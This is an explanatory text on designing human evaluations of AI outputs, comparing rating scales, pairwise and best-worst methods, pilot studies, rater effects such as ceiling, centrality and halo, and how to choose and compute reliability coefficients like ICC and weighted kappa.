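Song and colleagues ran the most direct test, using ten pairs of translation systems that an automatic measure had rated similar in quality. The same translators judged each passage in three ways. The table shows how much they agreed on which translation was better (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and how many pairs had a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

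| Method | Agreement, Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German | Pairs separated, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 6 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 6 |
| Choosing the better of two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 8 |

Choosing the better of two translations separated the most pairs of systems, and it cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. For one pair of English–German systems, however, both kinds of error marking found a significant difference, while choosing the better translation did not, and 37% of the choices were ties. Nobody knows the true order of these systems, so some of the extra differences could reflect a preference for something other than accuracy. The systems date from 2023, when GPT-4 was among the best.

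*Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models propose hypotheses, covers more recent models. Its judges scored the models' submissions on a five-point rubric and also compared them head to head. In scientific subjects, 95% to 98% of the rubric scores were 4 or higher, a severe ceiling effect. The head-to-head results spread the models over a range of 345 to 490 points, depending on the subject, while their average rubric scores differed by less than one point. These figures are in different units, so they don't show that the comparisons were more sensitive. To determine that, we would need to compare each spread with its own noise.

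The choice of method affected the rankings. The correlation between rankings from comparisons and rankings from rubric scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across subjects. In three subjects, Claude Opus 4.6 was in the top two on comparisons but not on rubric scores.

### Best-worst scaling and magnitude estimation in practice

The best evidence for best-worst scaling comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who used two methods to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In the first, crowdworkers gave each term 20 ratings on a nine-point scale. In the second, workers saw sets of four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. Each term appeared in eight different sets, and ten workers judged each set, so both methods used the same total number of annotations.

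The researchers then repeatedly split each method's annotations into random halves and correlated the scores from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations as the rating scale. Its advantage was greatest for phrases that are hard to place on a scale. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale.

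However, a best-worst annotation takes more reading than a rating, because the worker has to read four terms instead of one. When both methods reached 0.95, workers had read each term about 12 times for best-worst scaling and 10 times for the rating scale. Reading a word takes almost no time, so best-worst scaling still saved work by needing fewer annotations. If the items were 500-word AI answers, reading would take most of the time, and the saving could disappear.

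Best-worst scaling also did less well with AI outputs in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019). Three AI models wrote replies to 50 Reddit conversations, and four groups of 40 crowdworkers judged how readable and coherent the replies were, each group using a different method. One group used a six-point scale, and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two used magnitude estimation, in which the human reply had a value of 100 for one group and a value calculated by an automatic formula for the other. The researchers measured reliability both as consistency, which ignores differences in how severely people rate, and as agreement, which counts those differences as noise.

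| Method | Readability: consistency | Readability: agreement | Coherence: consistency | Coherence: agreement | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 33 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference = 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 43 |
| Magnitude estimation, calculated reference | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 43 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 33 |

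Only the six-point scale had lower agreement than consistency, as we would expect if some raters scored more harshly than others and the other methods removed that difference. For magnitude estimation, the shared reference may have removed it, but the researchers also normalised the scores before comparing them.

Magnitude estimation with a reference of 100 appears to perform best, but the raters may not have been measuring readability and coherence separately. Their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.1 on the six-point scale, and the researchers suspect that the reference value influenced both. The reliability coefficients also appear to be for the average of all 40 raters. If so, the reliability of one rater's readability scores was only about 0.07 on the six-point scale and 0.32 with magnitude estimation, and a study with three raters per answer would get much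 lower reliability than the table suggests.

### An older comparison of five methods

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), a study by Facebook researchers, compared five ways of judging chatbots. The chatbots are now outdated, the largest having 2.7 billion parameters, but few studies have tested so directly how sensitive different methods are.

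In two of the methods, a crowdworker chatted with one model, judged each of its replies, and then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. In a third, the worker saw replies from two models at every turn and picked the better one, which became part of the conversation. In the remaining two, workers read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. One used conversations between a person and a model, and the other used conversations a model had held with itself.

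Smith and colleagues compared their main model, BlenderBot, with three others. The first was the same model without a minimum reply length, so its replies were shorter. The second was a much smaller version. The third was the same size, but the only conversations it was trained on came from a large collection of Reddit posts. The table shows how often BlenderBot won under each method when workers judged which model they would rather talk to. For the single ratings, the researchers calculated how often BlenderBot's scores would be higher than the other model's in random samples.

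| Method | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against model without conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Single model, whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Two models, each reply | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Two models, whole conversation with a person | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Two models, whole conversation with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |

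No method was best overall. Pairwise choices detected the difference in length far better, probably because it is obvious when two replies are side by side. Choosing between individual replies worked best in the comparison with the model without conversation training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Scores for whole conversations worked best in the comparison with the smaller model, though only by a few percentage points.

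The researchers also estimated how many hours of work each method would need to reach a statistically significant result, including the time to train workers. Methods with higher win rates generally needed fewer hours. If every judgement is independent, a win rate of 77% becomes significant after about 17 judgements, but 56% needs about 280, and 49% would never show that BlenderBot was better.

Single ratings took less work to collect for several models. Rating all four models on three questions took about 18 hours, whereas comparing three pairs reply by reply on the same questions took about 52. These totals depend partly on how much data the researchers chose to collect. Single ratings also varied a lot from day to day, perhaps because different workers were available, so the researchers had to collect ratings of all four models at the same time.

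They assumed that BlenderBot was the better model, and counted a method as more sensitive if it favoured BlenderBot more strongly. This assumption is reasonable when the comparison is with the model without conversation training, but more doubtful when the models differ in reply length. If workers choose longer replies because they look more impressive side by side, a high win rate partly reflects bias, since someone who talks to only one chatbot may not notice or care about length.

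*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), a follow-up with four newer chatbots, compared 1-to-5 ratings and pairwise choices with yes/no labels for specific behaviours, such as contradicting an earlier statement. It concluded that the labels were best for measuring separate aspects of a conversation, consistent with the results for checklists.

### Can averages of ratings reverse a preference?

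Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that averaging scores from a Likert scale can put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a reader values one system's two stories at 2.9 each and another's at 2.1 and 3.1, and rounds each value up to the next whole number. The first system gets 3 and 3, and the second gets 3 and 4. The second has the higher average score (3.5 against 3), although the reader values its stories less on average (2.6 against 2.9). Rounding up adds less than one point to any score, so the order can only flip when the true averages are less than a point apart, but most improvements to AI models are probably smaller than that.

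Ordinary noise in raters' impressions makes such reversals unlikely. A story worth 2.9 will get a 3 from some raters and a 4 from others. If impressions are normally distributed around a story's true quality with a standard deviation of half a point, rounding distorts the difference between two stories' average ratings by less than 0.01 points, except near the ends of the scale.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's experiment doesn't show a clear reversal either. Ninety crowdworkers read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and scored them from 1 to 5. After reading five stories from each of two systems, they also estimated the chance that one was a better writer than the other. These estimates ranked the four models by size, with a significant difference at each step. The average ratings gave the same ranking, with gaps of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.24 points, but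 only the first gap was significant.

The ratings were therefore less sensitive, but they didn't reverse the ranking. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that their tests had nearly perfect statistical power, which would rule out a lack of data as the explanation. However, a test that is almost certain to detect a gap of 0.24 points should find an observed gap of that size significant. The only apparent reversal was that readers rated the largest model's stories above the human ones. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected no difference because earlier research had found that people couldn't tell which stories humans had written, but readers may still have liked the model's stories more.

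A stronger part of their objection is that the steps on a scale may not be equal. On the anchored scale for the ibuprofen question, a chatbot that always scores 3 has the same average as one that alternates between 1 and 5, but half of the second chatbot's answers could seriously harm the user. Reporting the share of answers at each score would show this. Another option is to use a statistical model that relies only on the order of the scores. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser ran simulations and found that such models detected small differences better than methods that assume equal steps.

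### Choosing by the difference you expect

The choice of method should depend on how large the difference is likely to be and where raters would notice it.

| Expected difference | Method |
|---|---|
| A point or more on an anchored scale, or a question of whether outputs are good enough | Single ratings |
| A fraction of a point between two or three models | Pairwise choice, with "better", "much better" and a tie |
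| Small differences among many short texts | Best-worst scaling |
| Faults that are obvious in a single reply | Judgements of each reply |
| Differences that build up over a conversation | Judgements of whole conversations |
| Mainly length or style | Single ratings, with some pairwise choices to see whether the order changes |

When there are many models and the differences between them are small, collecting more single ratings is usually better than comparing every pair. Each rater should score all the models' answers to a prompt, so that a harsh or lenient rater affects every model's scores equally.

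Researchers who need both a sensitive comparison and an absolute measure of quality can have raters see two outputs side by side and score each one. Song and colleagues' translators marked errors in pairs of translations this way. GPT-4's average score was almost the same whichever system it was paired with (−0.29 and −0.31), so showing a second translation did not seem to distort the scores.

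## Running a pilot and reading the spread of scores

Researchers can test a rating scale on a small set of outputs before paying to have a large set rated. A pilot with five raters and twenty outputs is far too small to show which model is better, but it can show whether nearly every output gets the same score or whether raters use the numbers quite differently.

### Choosing the outputs

The pilot outputs should cover the range of quality researchers expect in the main study. A study of two strong models needs a pilot on strong models, since a weak one would make the scale look more sensitive than it is.

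A rough guess at the quality of the outputs is enough to spread the sample. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected human ratings for 300 of 2,500 AI responses. AI judges had already scored all the responses, so Contreras sorted them into thirds by score and drew from each third, making sure that every model and prompt appeared. Contreras also warns that the figures for agreement between people and AI judges come from a deliberately varied sample. Such a sample usually raises agreement figures, and it also inflates measures of dispersion, so it is safer to choose part of the pilot at random and measure dispersion only on that part. The hand-picked outputs can show how raters treat very good and very bad answers.

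Researchers should add defects to some of the outputs. For example, they could delete the warning about kidneys from a good answer to the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, or change a dose. If the scale is sensitive, the damaged version will get a lower average score than the original. Google's team tested its checklist this way. Each rater should see only one version of an answer, because seeing both would turn the rating into a comparison. Half the raters can score the original of one answer and the damaged version of another, and the other half can score the opposite versions.

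A large defect shows whether a rater is paying attention. In *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025), researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who gave a human voice the same score as a badly degraded synthetic one. A small defect tests the scale. If raters miss it, the question or the anchors may be at fault, and discarding those raters would hide the problem. Even small defects are an imperfect test, because artificial errors rarely match the ones real models make, a point Gehrmann and colleagues raise about automatic measures of quality.

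### Preparing the raters

Raters need practice cases in which they score an answer, then see the intended score and the reason for it. Contreras gave each rater two practice cases, then six responses to rate and one check item with a known score. The most useful practice cases are probably good answers that fall just short of the top score, since raters are likely to disagree most about these.

In *MUSHRA-1S*, a study of speech quality, Lechler and Balić (2025) mixed four checks into every 20 recordings that listeners scored from 1 to 5. One was a poor recording, one was an excellent recording, and two tested whether listeners were following instructions. Lechler and Balić suggest that hearing both extremes also helped listeners use the scale consistently. Removing careless raters may make less difference than researchers hope. When Contreras re-ran the main analysis with only the raters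 who did well on the check items, the pattern of results hardly changed.

Each rater should also get the outputs in a different random order. An average answer may look better after a terrible one, and people may become stricter or more careless as they go on. If every rater saw the same order, these effects would influence the scores of the same outputs every time.

### Linking the raters

Ideally, every rater in the pilot scores every output. With five raters and twenty outputs, that takes only 100 ratings. If that is too expensive, the researchers need a linked design, in which raters share enough outputs for the researchers to compare how severely each rater scores. The table shows two ways of dividing six outputs among four raters, both with two ratings per output and three outputs per rater.

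| Output | Unlinked | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Ben | Ann, Ben |
| 2 | Ann, Ben | Ben, Cara |
| 3 | Ann, Ben | Cara, Dan |
| 4 | Cara, Dan | Dan, Ann |
| 5 | Cara, Dan | Ann, Cara |
| 6 | Cara, Dan | Ben, Dan |

Suppose outputs 4 to 6 score a point higher on average than outputs 1 to 3. In the unlinked design, researchers can't tell from the scores whether outputs 4 to 6 are better or Cara and Dan are more lenient. The researchers would have to assume either that the two pairs of raters are equally severe or that the two sets of outputs are equally good. In the linked design, each rater shares an output with each of the others, so a lenient rater will tend to give the higher score on the shared outputs.

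A linked design can use far fewer ratings than one in which every judge rates everything. Linacre (1997), in *Judging Plans and Facets*, describes 12 judges marking three essays by each of 32 students. If every judge marked every essay, there would be 1,152 ratings. A rotating plan, in which different judges overlap on different students, needs 180, and the smallest plan needs only 96, one for each essay. The smallest plan works because each student's three essays go to three different judges, which links those judges through the student. With AI outputs, the link would be through the model, and it would be weaker if the quality of a model's answers varied a lot. Linacre warns that fewer ratings give less precise results.

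When most outputs can get only one rating, it is best for all the raters to also score one small shared set, according to simulations or calculations of measurement error in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023). Errors with the shared set were still larger than when two raters scored everything. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (2000) tested this kind of link in an English speaking exam, where every rater scored six shared recordings as well as their own.

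A good plan can still fail if raters don't follow it. If they keep working with the same partner when they should switch, they can split into separate groups. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* therefore recommends starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, while there is still time to change who scores what.

### Measuring the spread

Suppose five raters each score the same twenty outputs on a seven-point scale. The table shows how often each rater used each number.

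| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5.25 | 1.48 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5.50 | 1.53 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.25 | 0.70 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 6.75 | 0.43 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 6.55 | 0.67 |
| All | 0 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 40 | 5.66 | 1.40 |

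Four measures describe the dispersion:

- The standard deviation of all 100 scores is 1.40.
- The share of scores in the top category is 40%, and in the bottom category 0%.
- The number of categories in effective use is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here that is 1/(0.02² + 0.07² + 0.14² + 0.17² + 0.20² + 0.40²), or about 3.9. The scores are about as varied as if the raters had used four numbers equally often.
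- Each rater's own range is 2 to 7 for Ann and Ben, 3 to 5 for Cara, 6 to 7 for Dan and 5 to 7 for Eve.

The first three measures look reasonable, apart from the many 7s, but they don't show how differently the raters behave. Only Ann and Ben used more than three different scores. All five raters scored the same outputs, so the gap between Cara's average of 4.25 and Dan's of 6.75 can only come from the raters. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores reduces the standard deviation from 1.40 to 1.06, which means that differences in severity caused about 42% of the variance.

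### Why a wide spread proves nothing

Random clicking on a seven-point scale gives a standard deviation of about 2.0, close to 7 categories in effective use, and only about 14% of scores at the top. By these measures, random clicking looks better than the invented pilot.

It matters whether the spread is between outputs or between raters of the same output. The next table shows four raters' scores for four outputs in two studies.

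| Output | Scores in study 1 | Average | Scores in study 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.25 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.75 | 6, 2, 3, 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 | 5, 6, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5.75 | 3, 5, 6, 2 | 4 |

Both studies contain four 2s, four 3s, four 5s and four 6s, so their overall spread is identical by any measure. In study 1, nearly all the spread is between outputs. In study 2, it is all between raters of the same output, so every output has the same average.

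Real data will rarely be this clear, because noise also makes the averages differ. If five people click at random, the average scores of twenty outputs will typically run from about 2.3 to 5.7. Noise alone should give the averages a variance equal to the variance between raters of the same output, divided by the number of raters. For random clicking, that is 4/5 = 0.8, or a standard deviation of about 0.9. The averages are evidence of sensitivity only if they vary by clearly more than this. The seeded defects provide a second check, since random clickers would give damaged and undamaged answers the same score on average.

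A rater with a narrow range may still be useful. If Dan's five 6s went to the five worst outputs, his ratings do reflect quality, though they can't separate the other fifteen from one another.

### Raters stretch the scale to fit the sample

Even a wide spread of scores may partly reflect which outputs were chosen. People tend to use the whole scale whatever they see, so in a set of good outputs they give low scores to the least good. This is called range-equalising bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured it by repeating an earlier listening test in which people scored speech from 187 sources, mostly computer systems and some human speakers, from 1 to 5. They ran four new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources respectively. The table shows how many of the 55 possible pairs among the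 top 11 sources had a statistically significant difference in each test.

| Sources in the test | Ratings per source | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 187 | 304 | 2 |
| 93 | 128 | 11 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 |

In the original test, no recording from the top 11 got a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and the score of the worst fell by 1.28 points. They still gave high scores more often than low ones, so absolute quality still affected their ratings.

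The narrower tests were also more sensitive. More ratings can't be the only reason, because the test with 93 sources found more differences than the original with fewer than half as many ratings per source. However, only 24 people took part in the smallest test, so some of its 25 differences may reflect their tastes. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an earlier study in which the significance results became stable only with 30 listeners.

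Range-equalising bias makes it risky to compare scores from separate studies. The speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that being rated alongside better systems may have lowered its score, although the listeners, sentences and other details also differed.

Because of the bias, a pilot in which raters use the full range doesn't show that the scale will work in the main study. A few terrible outputs can widen the overall spread while pushing the scores of the good ones together at the top. Even automatic measures, which have no such bias, show a wider spread when the sample includes a weak system. In *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026), the standard deviation of one such measure across speech systems fell from 3.83 to 1.51 when the researchers left out a single weak system. A pilot should therefore include few badly damaged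 answers, and researchers should leave them out when they calculate the spread.

Another approach is to give all the raters the same context. In the Spanish speech study, the researchers used a pilot to choose batches of five recordings, so that listeners heard a wide range of quality in every batch. Listeners may still stretch the scale, but they all stretch it over a similar range.

### Recognising ceilings, narrow ranges and halo

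A ceiling effect shows up as a large share of top scores. In the invented pilot, 40% of the scores were 7s, which would be a concern if the main study focused on the better outputs. In a floor effect, scores cluster at the bottom of the scale, which might happen if the prompts were too hard for every model.

When nearly everyone gives several outputs the top score of 7, researchers can show raters those outputs in pairs and ask which they prefer. If raters consistently prefer some of them, the outputs differ in ways the scores don't show. Researchers can also add defects to outputs on purpose. If an answer still gets a 7 after they remove an important warning, the standard for a 7 is too low.

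Cara's scores in the invented pilot show centrality. She gives good outputs lower scores than other raters do and poor outputs higher ones, a pattern that Eckes and Jin (2021) describe in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*. You can check for this by subtracting the other raters' average from Cara's score for each output. The difference might be +1 on an output that the others give an average of 2, and −1.5 on one that they give an average of 6.5. Noise in the other raters' average produces a mild version of this pattern for every rater, so it is best to look for raters who show it unusually strongly.

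Centrality needs its own check because severity doesn't reliably predict it. In Eckes and Jin's two studies of writing exams, severity and centrality were only moderately correlated in one and uncorrelated in the other. Centrality also changed the ranking of the candidates. This could happen when different raters score different outputs, since an excellent answer scored by Cara can end up below an ordinary one scored by Dan.

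Dan's ratings show restriction of range, a narrow spread around any part of the scale. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) treats centrality as a special case of it. A narrow range is evidence of a rater's habit only if other raters used more of the scale for the same outputs. Otherwise, the rater may just have received outputs of similar quality.

Halo occurs when a rater's general impression of an answer affects their scores for every dimension. A rater who likes an answer's friendly tone may also give it high marks for accuracy. The usual sign is a strong correlation between dimensions, but a good model may really be both more accurate and clearer than a bad one. Comparing raters can help separate the two explanations. Suppose accuracy and clarity have a correlation of 0.8 when the same person scores both, but 0.3 when one person scores accuracy and another scores clarity. Noise accounts for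 some of the drop. If two people's scores for the same dimension have a correlation of 0.6, dividing 0.3 by 0.6 gives an estimated correlation of 0.5 without noise. The remaining gap between 0.5 and 0.8 suggests halo.

A more direct test is to plant a factual error in a well-written answer without changing its style. If the clarity score falls along with the accuracy score, raters aren't judging the two separately.

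Gehrmann and colleagues describe studies in which rating each dimension in a separate task made the scores less correlated, though it cost more because people had to reread everything. A cheaper precaution is to vary the order of the dimensions and record it. According to Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, part of a software manual, researchers need to know the order to detect whether one score has influenced the next.

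### A ceiling despite strict instructions

In *PsychAgent*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the AI counsellor they built against two other AI systems. The AI model Gemini 3 and two graduate students with training in psychology scored 522 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 on ethics, interaction, intervention and perception.

To prevent inflated scores, the instructions made 3 the default when the counsellor's performance was unremarkable or there was little evidence. Raters were to give a 4 or 5 only when there was clear evidence, and to use 5 sparingly. All three raters still gave 4s and 5s about 80% of the time (78.8% to 81.7%).

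We can use the averages to work out the minimum share of scores that were 5s. The two students' average scores for PsychAgent were 4.30 and 4.37. If they gave only 4s and 5s, then 30% of the first student's scores and 37% of the second's were 5s. Any scores below 4 would make those shares higher.

The instructions may have failed because they mostly told raters to show restraint. The guide defined a 4 as "good with clear strengths and no major problems" and required several clear strengths for a 5. A fluent AI system can easily show several strengths in a long conversation, and a rater who sees them has no obvious reason not to give a 5.

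The ceiling effect was worst for perception. The two students also agreed least on this dimension, although skewed scores can lower some measures of agreement. The single perception score covered whether the counsellor understood the client's emotions, conveyed empathy, and helped the client towards self-understanding or hope, and a counsellor might do well on one of these and badly on another.

Despite the ceiling, all three raters put the systems in the same order, with PsychAgent first. The students' averages for the last system, TheraMind, were 3.74 and 3.65, more than half a point below PsychAgent's. With about 174 dialogues per system, the scale was sensitive enough to separate these three. It would probably be much worse at separating PsychAgent from a slightly better system or at picking out PsychAgent's best dialogues.

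### What to change first

When pilot scores cluster at the top of the scale, the best first step is usually to use harder prompts. If every model correctly answers a question about ibuprofen, a question about taking it with three other medicines may separate them. The prompts should still resemble what people ask. They should also be hard for models in general, because choosing prompts that one model failed in the pilot would bias the main study against that model.

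If the outputs differ but still get top scores, the next step is to write a more demanding top anchor. Researchers can sort the top-scoring outputs into better and worse, then write down what distinguishes the better ones. This gives raters a definite standard, unlike an instruction such as "use 5 sparingly".

Examples can also raise the standard that listeners apply. In Lechler and Balić's method, listeners score a recording from 0 to 100 while comparing it with the undamaged original and a deliberately poor version. The researchers tested it on four high-quality codecs, which are programs that compress speech. When they replaced the poor version with a less poor one, the codecs' scores fell and three of the codecs spread further apart. Ordinary five-point ratings could not separate any codec from the one ranked next to it.

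The choice of example can change the ranking as well as the spread. The codec Stablecodec scored below the codec ESC when the example was the worse of the two poor versions, but above it when the example was the better one. Lechler and Balić could not fully explain the change. For AI answers, the equivalent would be to show raters one excellent answer and one mediocre answer beside the scale, and to keep the same pair throughout the study.

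A third option is to ask narrower questions. The perception score in the PsychAgent study could be split into separate questions about understanding, empathy and practical hope. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a similar change at WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Raters had given each translation an overall score from 0 to 100, but as the systems improved, these scores often ranked human translations below machine ones. When experts marked specific errors instead, the human translations ranked highest, though using experts may explain part of the change.

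After each change, researchers should repeat the pilot and check whether the gap between the damaged and undamaged answers has grown relative to the disagreement between raters. A larger standard deviation alone doesn't show that the scale has become more sensitive, because a confusing new anchor could also increase it.

If good outputs still get nearly identical scores, raters can compare them directly. Cooper and Yamagishi describe pairwise comparison as an extreme case of narrowing the range, since the rater considers only two outputs. This method comes last because it requires more reading and gives up the absolute scores, but researchers can limit both drawbacks by comparing only the outputs that the scale fails to separate.

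## Measuring whether raters agree on which outputs are better

When several raters have scored the same outputs, researchers usually summarise the result in a reliability coefficient, such as the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). There are many of these coefficients, and ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) write in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that the same set of ratings can come out as anything from "poor" to "almost perfect" depending on which one is used, so researchers who want to defend their rating method could pick the most flattering one.

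### Four coefficients from one table

Suppose three raters score four outputs on a seven-point scale.

| Output | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The calculation starts with three "mean squares", which measure how much the scores vary between outputs, between raters, and for other reasons.

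- **Outputs.** The outputs' averages differ from the overall average of 3 by −1, 0, 0 and 1. The squares add up to 2. Multiplying by the three raters gives 6, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of outputs) gives a mean square of 2.
- **Raters.** The raters' averages differ from 3 by 1, 0 and −1. The squares again add up to 2. Multiplying by the four outputs gives 8, and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of raters) gives 4.
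- **Residual.** A scores a point above average and C a point below, so an output with an average of 3 should get 4, 3 and 2. Output 2 does, but output 3 gets 4, 2 and 3. Output 4 should get 5, 4 and 3, but gets 5, 5 and 2. That makes four errors of one point each. Their squares add up to 4, and dividing by 3 × 2 = 6 gives 0.667.

Noise inflates the first two mean squares, so we subtract the residual mean square from each before converting them to variances. The variance between outputs is (2 − 0.667)/3 = 0.444, and the variance between raters is (4 − 0.667)/4 = 0.833. The residual variance is 0.667. Rater severity therefore causes more of the variance here than output quality does.

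Every intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the variance between outputs divided by the sum of that variance and some of the noise variance. ICCs differ in which noise they include and in whether they divide that noise by the number of raters.

| Coefficient | Calculation | Value | What it tells us about |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) | 0.444 / (0.444 + 0.833 + 0.667) | 0.23 | The level of one rater's scores |
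| ICC(3,1) | 0.444 / (0.444 + 0.667) | 0.40 | The order of one rater's scores |
| ICC(2,3) | 0.444 / (0.444 + (0.833 + 0.667)/3) | 0.47 | The level of the average of three raters |
| ICC(3,3) | 0.444 / (0.444 + 0.667/3) | 0.67 | The order of the average of three raters |

Statistical software usually calculates ICCs directly from the mean squares, which gives the same values. For example, ICC(3,1) is (2 − 0.667)/(2 + 2 × 0.667) = 0.40.

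### Choosing between them

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) suggests choosing a coefficient by asking whether the same raters score everything, whether they represent a larger group, whether the study will use one rater's scores or an average, and whether the level of the scores matters or only their order.

If only the order of the outputs matters and every rater scores every output, differences in rater severity are harmless and ICC(3,1) or ICC(3,3) is appropriate. If the researchers want to know whether a chatbot's answers reach a certain standard, such as an average of 5, those differences count as error and they need ICC(2,1) or ICC(2,3). The same applies if different raters will score different outputs.

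The labels cause some confusion. In the original 1979 scheme, labels starting with 3 are for studies where the raters are the only ones of interest, and labels starting with 2 are for studies where they are a sample from a larger group. Few researchers care only about the particular raters they used, and Ten Hove and colleagues argue that raters should seldom, if ever, be treated that way. A newer notation avoids the problem by using A for absolute agreement and C for consistency. ICC(C,1) has the same formula as ICC(3,1) but allows the raters to be a sample, so it is the better label for most AI studies.

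The reliability coefficient should reflect the number of people who will rate each output in the planned study. If five people rate each output in the pilot but only one will do so in the main study, the relevant figure is the reliability of a single rater's scores rather than that of the five-person average.

Another version, the one-way ICC, is for studies in which each output has its own set of raters. It can't separate raters' severity from other noise. If we didn't know who gave which score in the table above, we would have to use this version, and the single-rater coefficient would be 0.10. Many studies fall in between, with a pool of raters who each score some of the outputs. Ten Hove and colleagues warn against analysing such data as if everyone had scored everything, or as if no rater had scored more than one output. Software that estimates the variances directly can handle the missing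 scores if the raters overlap enough.

### Predicting the reliability of an average

The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of one rater's scores, r, into the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the table above, the single-rater consistency of 0.40 becomes 3 × 0.40 / (1 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.67 for three raters, the same as ICC(3,3). For six raters it would be 0.80, with each additional rater helping less than the one before.

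Averaging can make very inconsistent ratings usable. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, collected ratings from 921 people on how strongly certain properties applied to words, such as how unpleasant a knife is. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.40 for words on their own, and 0.27 and 0.24 for words in two kinds of sentence. For the average of eight people, the figures were 0.84, 0.74 and 0.72. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the single-person figures gives almost exactly the eight-person figures, but this doesn't confirm that the formula works, because both sets come from the same ratings and variances. A test would be to recruit eight new people and compare their average ratings with those of the first eight.

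The formula assumes that additional raters are like the existing ones and that their errors are independent. Adding cheaper, less careful raters will improve reliability by less than the formula predicts. Averaging also doesn't remove biases that the raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Percentage agreement, weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs of ratings of the same output that are identical. The table of four outputs has twelve such pairs, three for each output, and only one matches (the two 5s for output 4), so agreement is 8%. This measure treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 7, so it is a poor choice for a rating scale. It is more useful for yes/no verdicts, when someone will act on a single rater's answer and wants to know how often another rater would have answered differently.

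Raters can also agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement we would expect if each kept the same mix of scores but handed them out at random. Weighted kappa does the same but counts large disagreements more heavily, usually by squaring the gap between the scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − average squared gap / average squared gap expected by chance

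Raters A and B differ by 1, 1, 2 and 0 points on the four outputs, so their average squared gap is 1.5. Pairing each of A's scores with each of B's gives an average squared gap of 3. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.50, whereas ordinary kappa, which counts all mismatches equally, is only 0.14. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that weighted kappa with squared gaps estimates the ICC. The match is rough with only four outputs, where ICC(2,1) for A and B is 0.57.

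Weighted kappa suits two regular raters who use an ordered scale. With more raters, researchers can calculate it for each pair, which may reveal a problem that doesn't show in an overall coefficient. Weighted kappa is 0.10 for raters A and C, and zero for B and C. B's and C's scores are also uncorrelated, so C's severity is not the only problem.

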